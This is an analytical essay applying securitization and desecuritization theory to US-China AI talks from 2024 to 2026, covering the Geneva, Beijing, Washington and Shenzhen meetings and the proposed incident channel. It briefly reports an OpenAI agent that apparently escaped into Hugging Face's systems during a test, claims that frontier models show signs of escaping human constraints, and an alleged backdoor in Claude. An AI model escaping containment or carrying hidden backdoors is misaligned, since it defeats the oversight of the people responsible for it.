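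In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the not-too-distant future, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns, as CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports. Yet later that month he and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that the two countries shared a risk but were still competing. A leader can apparently agree to some joint precautions without believing that humanity is in danger, though he may not agree to demanding ones.

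### A warning in *Qiushi*

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026) by Qing Yuan (青原). The essay's warning about an intelligence explosion drew attention abroad. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect, and that this might even threaten human survival. Qiushi reposted this part of the essay on its website on November 27, so an editor evidently did not consider it a mistake.

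Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Others read the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

Qing lists the warning among dangers that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The remedies are mostly risk-management tools (laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response), with AI always under human control. Qing does not call for slower development. Because trust between the great powers is low, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are sensible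 areas for practicing cooperation, but they are very different from the problem of a machine that threatens human survival.

The essay also has a national side. Qing accuses "individual countries", which can only mean the United States, of 泛安全化 (treating far too many things as security matters) and of splitting the world's AI industry with repeated rounds of export controls. Qing also objects to countries that put their own security above that of others. So an author who warns about the survival of humanity also asks for something that would help China catch up.

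Hobson and Corry would expect this, and Americans can do the same in reverse. An official who wants to keep the best chips out of China can say that, for everyone's sake, dangerous technology must not spread. Each government is likely to prefer the version of humanity's interest that requires it to give up the least. The warnings can still be sincere, but this preference makes them hard for the other side to judge.

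### Rivals with a common danger

Sears describes the two stories as competitors, and for some policies they are. A laboratory cannot both wait for its safety tests and release its model first. But rival governments can want the same limit even if each cares only about its own nation. Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, observes that national security and the security of humanity are often intertwined, because a catastrophe for civilization would also destroy the nation each government wants to protect. An American president who thinks that a superintelligence could kill Americans has a selfish reason to want Chinese laboratories to be careful, and Xi has the same reason to care about American ones.

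This is also easier politically. A president who can justify an agreement to Congress as protection for the United States avoids Buzan and Wæver's problem of finding an audience for appeals on behalf of humanity. The range of possible deals widens most when both governments see the technology as a shared danger, whether they say they are protecting their own nation or humanity.

The two stories are hardest to combine when a government believes that a careless rival is about to win the race for advanced AI. It may conclude that humanity will be safe only if its own country wins, and so treat the danger to humanity as a reason to speed up instead of holding back. Aschenbrenner's argument comes close to this. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, and each country could cite the other's haste as proof of its carelessness.

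A foreign government could test whether China's leaders would give up anything for the survival of humanity by offering a limit on the largest training runs that applied to both countries' laboratories, and seeing whether Beijing would accept inspectors. Chinese officials could test Washington the same way. Neither government can learn what the other would give up from an essay in a journal such as *Qiushi*.

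## What desecuritization is and the forms it could take for AI

Desecuritization means moving an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics, where governments can bargain over it. If a government treats AI as an emergency, this has to happen before its officials can propose limits on training runs that inspectors would check. Hansen notes that the founders of securitization theory preferred desecuritization in the long run.

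Enhager, in *Spaces of desecuritisation*, quotes the 1998 book's reason for preferring desecuritization: security is "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics". In an emergency a few officials decide, often in secret, and can treat objections as obstruction. Ordinary politics lets more people take part, and Hansen adds that it can change how opponents see each other and what they want, which matters if their existing demands leave no room for a deal.

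An issue can also leave emergency treatment without reaching public debate. Hansen imagines that an affordable cure for AIDS is found and health officials then manage the disease as a technical matter. They might keep it out of politics because a public argument could endanger their budget or lead someone to call the disease a threat again. Governments could do the same with AI by handing it to testing laboratories and standards bodies. But how much danger to accept is a political choice, and few people would be able to contest it. Hansen therefore suggests reserving the word desecuritization for moves into open debate.

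### Why nobody can declare it

A president who declared that Chinese AI no longer threatened the nation would keep the audience thinking about threats, and opponents could answer with intelligence estimates. Hansen explains that such a declaration uses the language of security to announce that an issue is no longer a matter of security. People come to see a rival differently by dealing with it as something other than an enemy, not by first agreeing that it is harmless. Trade officials might negotiate the price of chips and scientists might compare ways of testing models, until few of them were still asking about survival.

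According to Enhager, scholars mostly see desecuritization as a gradual process in which speakers and audiences respond to each other. They disagree about how it begins. Some think a leader can start it with a conciliatory gesture, and others think threats simply fade from people's minds.

In 2000 Wæver listed three strategies for desecuritization: not describing an issue as a threat, handling a securitized issue without provoking the other side into countermeasures, and moving the issue back into normal politics. Critics replied that only the third takes an issue out of emergency politics. The other two are still useful for AI, because much of it has not yet become a security matter. Keeping scientific exchanges out of the chip dispute, for example, is probably easier than restoring them after a ban.

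Secrecy makes desecuritization harder. Hansen points out that securitization lets officials withhold the information the public would need to call for its end. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by private letter in June 2026, it gave no public reasons, so outsiders could not judge the evidence.

Habit is another obstacle, because agencies can keep treating something as a security matter long after anyone has made a speech about it, leaving no claim to withdraw. An export official can refuse licenses for years without mentioning survival. Politicians can also soften their language and keep the policy. In Hansen's example, a politician avoids calling immigrants a threat and says that they are "better helped in their own environments", while border controls stay as harsh as before. A friendly summit is therefore weak evidence of desecuritization unless officials also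 begin to handle licenses, visas or inspections differently.

### Four forms

Hansen sorted earlier studies of desecuritization into four forms. They are ideal types, and a real case may combine several. Hansen's article does not discuss AI, so the applications to AI in the last column of the table are not Hansen's.

| Form | What happens | Historical case | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
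| Change through stabilization | Rivals accept each other's position and treat more of their dealings as ordinary, though the conflict continues | Détente in the Cold War | Incident channels and agreed rules |
| Replacement | Another threat takes the place of the old one | Turkey's relations with its neighbors in the 2000s | A joint campaign against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI |
| Rearticulation | A political settlement removes the original grievance | The Danish-German border | A settlement on access to AI and its benefits |
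| Silencing | The issue disappears from discussion while people remain at risk | Female ex-combatants in Sierra Leone | Dismissing the dangers of AI as hype |

Wæver drew the idea from détente. During the Cold War, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe could back up their claims of a threat to the system by suppressing unrest, in Wæver's words, "with the help of friends with tanks". Western governments could not force them to change without risking nuclear war. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt therefore proposed "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". If the West stopped challenging the regimes' existence, the regimes would have less excuse to call trade, travel or a petition a security matter, and their citizens would gain some room for politics. Much of the East-West argument over human rights in the 1970s and 1980s was about which contacts were normal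 and which counted as interference.

Wæver thinks détente softened Eastern societies enough to make another kind of change possible, though he does not credit it with directly causing the revolutions of 1989. Its drawback was that it meant respecting the security interests of governments that had never won a free election. Hansen recalls that in the late 1980s Wæver advised Western governments not to directly support opposition groups in the East.

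For AI, this form would make the rivalry between the United States and China less alarming without ending it. It includes the incident channel they agreed on in 2026, and would also include rules against attacking each other's data centers or giving an AI system control over nuclear weapons. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, Chinese officials could use the channel to ask what happened before deciding it was an attack. Each incident that turns out to be an accident makes it easier to treat the next one as a nuisance.

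Détente depended on a balance that hardly moved, while the AI balance can change within months. Wæver wrote at the time, as Hansen quotes him, that détente was only possible "when the fundamental structure is stable". But both countries still have nuclear weapons, so this form could work as long as neither government expects AI to make the other's weapons useless.

Hansen draws her examples of replacement mainly from Turkey. One study found that Turkish leaders stopped treating Syria and Iran as security problems while they began to treat northern Iraq as one. The political theorist Andreas Behnke thinks something like this always happens, following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that a political community cannot exist without an enemy. The founders of securitization theory took their idea of security partly from Schmitt but did not accept that all politics works this way.

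Washington and Beijing could find a common enemy in terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen, or criminals who use it to break into banks. Neither government would have to trust the other very far, because each would be protecting itself. But both governments would keep their emergency powers and use them against someone else. The campaign could also hurt China more than the United States, because the surest way to keep a model from criminals is to stop companies from publishing it for anyone to download, and most of the best downloadable models are Chinese. Beijing could soon see the campaign as another American attempt to hold back its industry.

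Wæver describes a gentler version, in which Europeans after 1945 feared a return to their own past of war with one another. This fear gave them a reason to cooperate without a foreign enemy. An AI arms race could give both governments a similar reason if they came to see the race itself as the danger. The race would be harder to fear, though, because Europeans had lived through their wars, while nobody has yet lived through a catastrophe caused by racing to build AI.

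Rearticulation goes further because it settles the dispute. Denmark and the German states fought over the duchy of Schleswig from 1848 to 1850 and again in 1864. In 1920 the inhabitants voted, the north joined Denmark, and the south stayed with Germany. Both countries later adopted policies to protect the Danish and German minorities left on either side of the border, and today hardly anyone in either country worries about it. The settlement also depended on Germany's defeat in the First World War, which had left it in no position to refuse a vote.

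A comparable settlement on AI would have to address what each country fears. China might get dependable access to chips and a say over international rules. The United States might get limits, verified by inspection, on the most dangerous military uses and the largest training runs. Other countries could receive a share of the medical and economic benefits, giving them a reason to support the settlement. This is close to what Kivimäki calls peacification, since it repairs a relationship instead of overpowering an opponent. It would also face the commitment problem, because China would have to believe that a later US president would not cut off the chips. Hansen warns that no settlement is ever final, as politicians can always revive an old conflict. A settlement on AI would also have to be renegotiated as the technology changed, unlike the Schleswig vote, which divided fixed territory.

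Silencing is the form that fits the theory least well. In a study that Hansen discusses, Megan MacKenzie found that after the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid agencies and their local partners described women who had fought as "abductees, camp followers, domestic workers, and sex slaves". The agencies regarded male ex-combatants as a danger to the peace and paid for programs to return them to civilian life. Because the women were no longer seen as a security concern, they lost out on money and attention.

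Silence may also cause trouble later. In postwar Yugoslavia, people could not openly discuss the massacres that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed during the Second World War. Politicians revived the subject in the late 1980s to rally supporters, and Hansen suggests that the earlier silence may have helped them.

A government could end talk of an AI emergency by dismissing the danger as hype. Arguing from evidence that the danger is exaggerated is part of ordinary politics, and the argument may be right. Dismissal becomes silencing when officials stop testing models or collecting incident reports because they assume there is nothing to find. If the danger turns out to be real, the public will have had no warning, and the government may adopt much harsher measures than it would have needed earlier.

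### Gorbachev in Murmansk

Hansen's other example of rearticulation is a speech that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, gave in October 1987 in Murmansk, a city near the Soviet Northern Fleet's bases and seas full of nuclear submarines. Gorbachev proposed to turn the Arctic into a "zone of peace". Radio Canada International's *The Arctic Region’s 25th Anniversary* lists six goals, including a nuclear-free zone in Northern Europe, limits on naval activity, joint development of resources and a conference on Arctic science. *Mikhail Gorbachev, the Murmansk Initiative, and the Desecuritization of Interstate Relations* (Åtland, 2008) argues that the speech came to mark the beginning of the end of the Cold War in the Arctic.

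The military proposals achieved almost nothing. *“Murmansk Initiatives” by M. Gorbachev and Their Implementation in the Arctic Region* (Panikar, Sokolova and Vilken, 2026) traces the responses up to 1990, drawing partly on Soviet diplomatic files. Finland and Sweden, which did not belong to NATO, were the most enthusiastic. The Nordic members of NATO and Canada were cautious, and the United States in effect rejected the proposals. A White House spokesperson said that the Soviet Union had long tried to restrict Western navigation in those seas. Moscow invited Arctic countries to send observers to a naval exercise in September 1988, but none of them did.

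The civilian proposals did much better. Scientists founded the International Arctic Science Committee. Finland called a conference on protecting the Arctic environment, and in 1989 Canada signed a cooperation agreement with Moscow. The Soviet Union and Sweden also settled an old dispute over their sea boundary in the Baltic by giving Sweden 75% of the contested area. Panikar and colleagues think the civilian topics were easier because scientists wanted results and had few political motives, and because research cost little.

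So the speech is only a partial example of rearticulation. Hansen quotes Åtland's claim that Gorbachev tried to take non-military issues off the national security agenda, and on those issues he largely succeeded. But the two sides had not settled their dispute over submarines, so on military matters the Arctic looked more like détente, with the conflict still in the background. The speech was also not the only cause of the change. Schaller places it among the treaties on missiles and conventional forces that the two sides signed between 1987 and 1991, and cooperation in the north might have grown without the speech.

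Some Soviet officials resisted even the civilian part. Gorbachev had offered to open the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along the Siberian coast, to foreign vessels. The State Commission for Arctic Affairs worried about losing control of it and asked for proposals to protect Soviet interests. The government then adopted new rules that strengthened its control of the route, perhaps using the environment as a pretext. Even after a leader announces a more open policy, the agencies that have to carry it out can keep protecting the same interests as before.

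After Russian explorers planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole in 2007, politicians and journalists began to talk of a scramble for the Arctic. The Arctic Institute's *Desecuritization as Displacement of Controversy* describes how the five states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean responded in May 2008 by declaring that international law and geology would determine their boundaries. This reduced the risk of a clash between the states, but it did not satisfy Indigenous peoples who questioned the states' right to divide the region. Hoogensen Gjørv and Hodgson's *“Arctic Exceptionalism” or “comprehensive security”?* also finds the popular story of an exceptionally peaceful Arctic too simple. Like the 2008 declaration, an agreement between the United States and China on computing power could calm the rivalry between them but leave them in dispute with countries that had no part in writing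 it.

For AI, the Murmansk case supports starting with civilian subjects, such as methods for testing models or research on medical uses. It gives much less reason to think that success on those subjects will spread to weapons, since American and Soviet submarines kept following each other under the ice while the scientists were planning their committee.

### Calming and alarming at once

Gorbachev desecuritized Soviet relations with the Nordic countries and securitized the American navy in the same speech. He praised the Nordic leaders and spoke of common interests with them, but he also warned of the "chilling breath of the Pentagon's 'polar strategy'", in the translation used by Panikar and colleagues.

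Jonathan Luke Austin and Philippe Beaulieu-Brossard found that securitizing and desecuritizing moves often happen at the same time, though the idea of a single scale from emergency to normal politics suggests this would be less common. A speaker may reassure one group by separating it from another that the speaker still presents as dangerous. Six days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, for example, President George W. Bush visited a mosque in Washington and said that Islam was peace, while his government prepared for a war on terrorism. Bush was probably sincere, but he also implied that Muslims were safe as long as they were the right kind of Muslim.

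Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard see a danger in desecuritization when the speaker is powerful. As Enhager explains their argument, the stronger side can demand that others become more like itself, and favor those it regards as "moderates" over "radicals". Desecuritization can then become "deeply oppressive". For example, an American government might welcome Chinese AI companies that cut their ties with the Chinese army and accept American rules, and treat all others as enemies. Though the American government would see this as an opening, the Chinese government would see it as an attempt to split its industry.

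Leaders also have several audiences. A president can calm a foreign government in private and alarm voters the same evening, and each audience will hear what the president told the other. The American government agreed to regular talks on AI with China in September 2026 and tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in November. Both actions are real policy, so it is more useful to ask which issues have become easier to discuss, and with whom.

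### If the danger is real

People who expect superintelligence soon may object that if a system that could kill everyone is two years away, a government that returns AI to ordinary political bargaining is wasting the time it has left. The founders of securitization theory do not rule out emergency measures in such cases. Wæver wrote in 2000 (quoted in Hansen) that some scenarios are "sufficiently worrisome that responsibility will entail securitisation in order to block the worst". But he refused to give general rules for recognizing them, because he thought each situation was unique and people had to take responsibility for their choice.

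Rita Floyd offers rules for when securitization is morally justified. In her account, something can count as securitization without an existential threat, but it is justified only if such a threat objectively exists, the referent object morally deserves protection, and the response is appropriate to the threat. In later work she adds, among other things, that the measures must have a reasonable chance of success and that even a justified securitization must end once the threat has been neutralized.

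The fear that China will win meets these standards poorly, because there is little evidence that AI could defeat the American nuclear deterrent. An all-out race would also be an inappropriate response if it made a loss of control more likely. The fear of uncontrollable AI meets them better, because humanity plainly deserves protection, though people disagree about whether the threat exists and how near it is. Floyd's conditions cannot settle that disagreement, but they require anyone who asks for emergency powers to say what the danger is and how the powers would reduce it.

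Even if the emergency were justified, the two governments would still need to talk. An American president can shut down an American laboratory by emergency order but not a Chinese one, so stopping a Chinese laboratory without a war requires an agreement. Ordinary politics can also move faster than people expect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled their dispute over two models in 18 days.

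If AI research accelerates enough, even 18 days could be too long. Legislatures and negotiators can agree in advance on what will trigger action. A law or treaty might require training to stop automatically when a model passes a certain test of dangerous abilities, and allow it to resume only after a review. People would argue about the threshold at the usual speed of politics, and officials would have to act quickly only when a model reached it.

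### Going first

A rival may take advantage of a government that stops treating it as a threat. Panikar and colleagues think this happened to the Soviet Union. They write that its leaders in this period often made unilateral concessions that damaged the national interest, and that even Western observers frequently took Moscow's one-sided arms reductions as a sign of weakness. Their judgment partly reflects a Russian national view, and the Soviet economy gave Gorbachev few good alternatives. But the danger is real, and in the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for an AI race, a state that holds back while the other races gets nothing.

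A country can desecuritize AI without disarming. It can keep its chips, laboratories and missiles while its diplomats negotiate trade-offs over AI. West Germany stayed in NATO while Brandt pursued détente, and the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads between them after SALT I.

A government can also make its first step small, conditional and easy to reverse. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such tests. Kennedy risked little, because instruments could detect a large explosion in the air and he could have resumed testing if the Soviets had exploited the pause.

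Secret training runs are harder to detect than nuclear explosions, so an opening move on AI should concern something both sides can see. One government might publish the results of its safety tests, or license a particular chip for six months, and say what it expects in return. If the other government did not reciprocate, the first would have lost a few months of secrecy or some chips. A mutual promise to hold back on the most capable models would be a poor first step, because the other government could break it in secret.

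### Safety without alarm

People give money and attention to what they fear. Barry Buzan, one of the theory's founders, wrote that appeals to national security are a very powerful way to mobilize a society, and Wæver quotes him when discussing whether to treat environmental damage as a security problem. In Sierra Leone, male fighters got help because people feared them. If governments stop talking about AI as a matter of survival, they may also stop funding work to make it safe.

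Wæver argued that calling the environment a security issue attracts the wrong kind of attention. It encourages people to look for an enemy abroad and overlook their own contribution to the problem. It also favors centralized state action, which works better against an invasion than against pollution from millions of sources. Similarly, when Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against California's AI safety bill in 2024, it used the fear of China to argue for fewer safety tests.

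Buzan preferred to treat environmental damage as part of the economy, so that producers, consumers and tax officials would have to count its costs. The equivalents for AI are liability for harm, compulsory insurance, independent audits and a duty to report accidents. These give a company a reason to be careful every day, whether or not its managers believe in superintelligence. They would work better for common harms than for a catastrophe that has never happened, because insurers cannot easily price one and no company could pay for the damage. Rules for the most capable systems would still need government enforcement.

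Once such duties are in law, they no longer depend on public alarm. Investigators routinely examine airliner crashes, though few people regard flying as an emergency. Passing the law may still take a shock. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board.

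## US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

A safety law binds only the companies a government can reach, so the United States and China each need the other's cooperation to influence AI built there. Their officials have been trying to discuss AI since 2024, with one long interruption.

### Geneva, and one sentence about nuclear weapons

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks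 in detail, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Both accounts describe this as a mismatch between the delegations, but the two sides also disagreed about what was negotiable. The Chinese officials had come to bargain for chips. The Americans were willing to discuss catastrophe at length, but not to trade chips for promises about safety. In Geneva, chips were therefore further from ordinary bargaining than the dangers of AI were.

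In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping both declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each government thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. A statement like this needs no inspectors, because neither side has much to gain by breaking it. It may still be useful within each country, since a general who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to contradict the president's public statement.

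The two governments did not hold another official dialogue on AI for more than two years after Geneva. In that time Trump returned to office and escalated the trade war with China.

### Beijing, May 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were aimed at keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He called them one of the visit's three most important achievements, along with the agreements on trade and investment.

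Anthropic's Mythos model had done much to restart the conversation. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to April 7, when Anthropic announced the model and its skill at hacking. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, and argued that both countries now took extreme risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab had begun running its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to Anthropic's.

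Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but none took place that summer. On September 3, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that came close to the best American ones, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of AI hegemonism. Xiao also writes that a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

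The two sides finally discussed AI during their economic and trade talks, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21. Bessent led the preparations for an incident channel at those meetings, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington.

### Two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit ended on Friday, September 25, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) appeared late that night. China's State Council published its own list of results on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are three sentences long and nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

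The American and Chinese texts differ mostly in the names they use. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" throughout, although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The Americans also promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". These differences need not cause trouble, since the two governments evidently mean the same technology. But because they reported their agreement on a name differently, outsiders have reason to be careful with more important agreements that only one of them has announced.

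Alongside the AI passages, the two governments reported ordinary business. They said they would seek lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that China would buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Chinese statement added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

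Within days, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump had said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What an incident channel could do

Xiao recounts a case that shows why the two governments might want one. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. If the agent had entered a Chinese power company's systems instead, officials in Beijing might have had very little time to decide whether the United States was attacking them.

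When a government says an intrusion was an accident, the timing of its message is more informative than the content, because an attacker would send the same message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all serious intrusions are deliberate. A government whose company caused an accident manages to warn the other side before the other side notices in 80% of cases, while a government that ordered an attack gives such a warning, as a trick, in 10%. An early warning then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to about 89%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 18%.

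The second number reflects a drawback of the channel. Once both governments expect early warnings, each will take the other's silence as a sign of guilt, even if the other government is silent only because its own companies have not told it anything. Companies and universities know what the models are doing, but governments have the authority to handle a crisis, a problem Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap." A channel between two treasuries or foreign ministries will work badly unless laboratories must quickly report accidents to their own governments.

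Much about the channel is undecided, or at least unpublished. Stan notes that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements leave out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. That threshold is awkward because an official would have to call an accident a security threat to assure the other side that it wasn't an attack. Xiao's broader list includes unexpected model behavior and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Frequent reports of minor problems would also give the two sides practice before a serious one.

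### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, but the two presidents still discussed AI.

Bessent described the most concrete result to CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later he spoke only of launching a major operation. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses its target, while the last would let the drone choose alone if a person had ordered the operation. The word "involved" also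 sets a low standard, because it would cover an officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is one leader's proposal about AI in general, and the article does not mention a military rule. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

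The guardrails are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish them, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump also spoke that month of "joint guardrails". Neither phrase came with a list of what would be forbidden. BigGo Finance's account of the guardrails deserves some caution because another part of its report conflicts with a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. BigGo Finance reports that the two sides agreed to keep their tariff truce, which expires in January, whereas the Reuters story suggests that they left that decision for the next summit.

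On the same day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews contrasted his position with Xi's in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States can consistently agree on a rule with China while refusing to let an international body write rules for both countries. But Trump's position leaves a disagreement with China, which wants shared standards and has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

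| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Affirmed by Biden, 2024 | Affirmed by Xi, 2024 | Agreed, not binding |
| Regular dialogue | "SI Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | Agreed |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Agreed; triggers and staffing not public |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in the September AI passage | Promised |
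| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | General call for human control | Announced by one side |
| "Guardrails" | Announced by Trump | Not in Xinhua's account | Promised, without content |
| Limits on training or releases, inspections | Not in the September AI passage | Not in the September AI passage | Off the table |
| The most advanced chips | Sales still blocked | A long-standing Chinese complaint | Off the table |

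Access to the best American models is also not open to negotiation. None of the organizations Anthropic gave Mythos to was Chinese, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

### A seminar or a negotiation?

American experts who support the talks disagree about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test whether models can help with hacking or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and how they reduce those dangers. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

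In passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls under Biden, proposes safety agreements that would probably hold back Chinese AI to some extent and put "modest constraints" on American AI as well. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this treats the dialogue as arms control, which they say requires more trust than the two governments have. They would consider red lines and restrictions on releases only after a long period of building confidence. The industry analyst Paul Triolo takes a position between theirs and McGuire's. He wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation, which MacCarthy and Schonander also think is too much for the next phase.

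The parallel approach avoids the commitment problem. If each country does only what it would do anyway, neither has to worry about the other cheating. Chinese engineers who learn a better way to test a model have their own reasons to use it, whatever Washington does.

For the same reason, the approach can't stop a race. If the payoffs are what race advocates assume, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so technical seminars wouldn't change its choice. They could help more if both governments would prefer to hold back and are racing only because each misjudges the other, since regular contact might correct the mistake. MacCarthy and Schonander's plan is therefore adequate if the problem is mostly ignorance, but McGuire's more ambitious plan is needed if the two countries' interests really conflict.

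McGuire's plan has a different weakness, which is that China seems to gain little from it. He wants the talks to exclude export controls, which he would tighten, and he describes the limits on the United States as modest. China would accept constraints on its laboratories, and probably inspectors, without getting the one thing its officials asked for in Geneva. A shared fear of disaster might be reason enough to agree, but the plan rules out the most obvious concession the United States could offer in a bargain that already looks difficult.

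MacCarthy and Schonander also exclude chips from the talks, as does Singer, who rejects any trade of "chips for safety". If the talks are separate, a dispute over chips need not end a discussion of pathogens. But governments often reach agreement by trading one issue for another, and experts who rule this out in advance are calling for negotiations on AI while treating part of AI policy as non-negotiable.

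Chinese scholars who favor talks have their own conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University uses the vocabulary of securitization theory, warning that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI". She applies the same warning to open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. She supports sharing incident reports and test methods, but says China would not accept rules that the United States had defined by itself. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would build on the nuclear statement of 2024. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would rather work out detailed red lines, then bring in Russia, Britain and France.

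### Is AI returning to ordinary politics?

One reading of these two years is that AI is being desecuritized. The subject moved to officials who also negotiate over soybeans. In a speech on November 10, Bessent described the AI dialogue alongside a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and said the aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) credits the Beijing summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework". The meetings have also continued despite threats of sanctions, new chip controls and a spying scandal around the head of Nvidia, any of which could have been an excuse to cancel.

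This looks like détente, in which rivals make their dealings more predictable while their conflict continues. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly concluded that the Beijing summit left strategic competition unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving them.

Talks alone are weak evidence that AI is returning to ordinary politics, though, because governments also talk during emergencies. How officials behave between summits is better evidence, and most changes there have gone the other way. Xiao observes that the White House's orders on AI in June placed safety firmly within national security, and that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet. If AI were returning to ordinary politics, visas and joint research should be getting easier. The claim that it is returning would be hard to defend if a dispute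 over chips or spying ended the dialogue, or if both governments kept meeting but refused year after year to discuss anything that either would find hard to give up.

### Has fear of the machine replaced fear of the rival?

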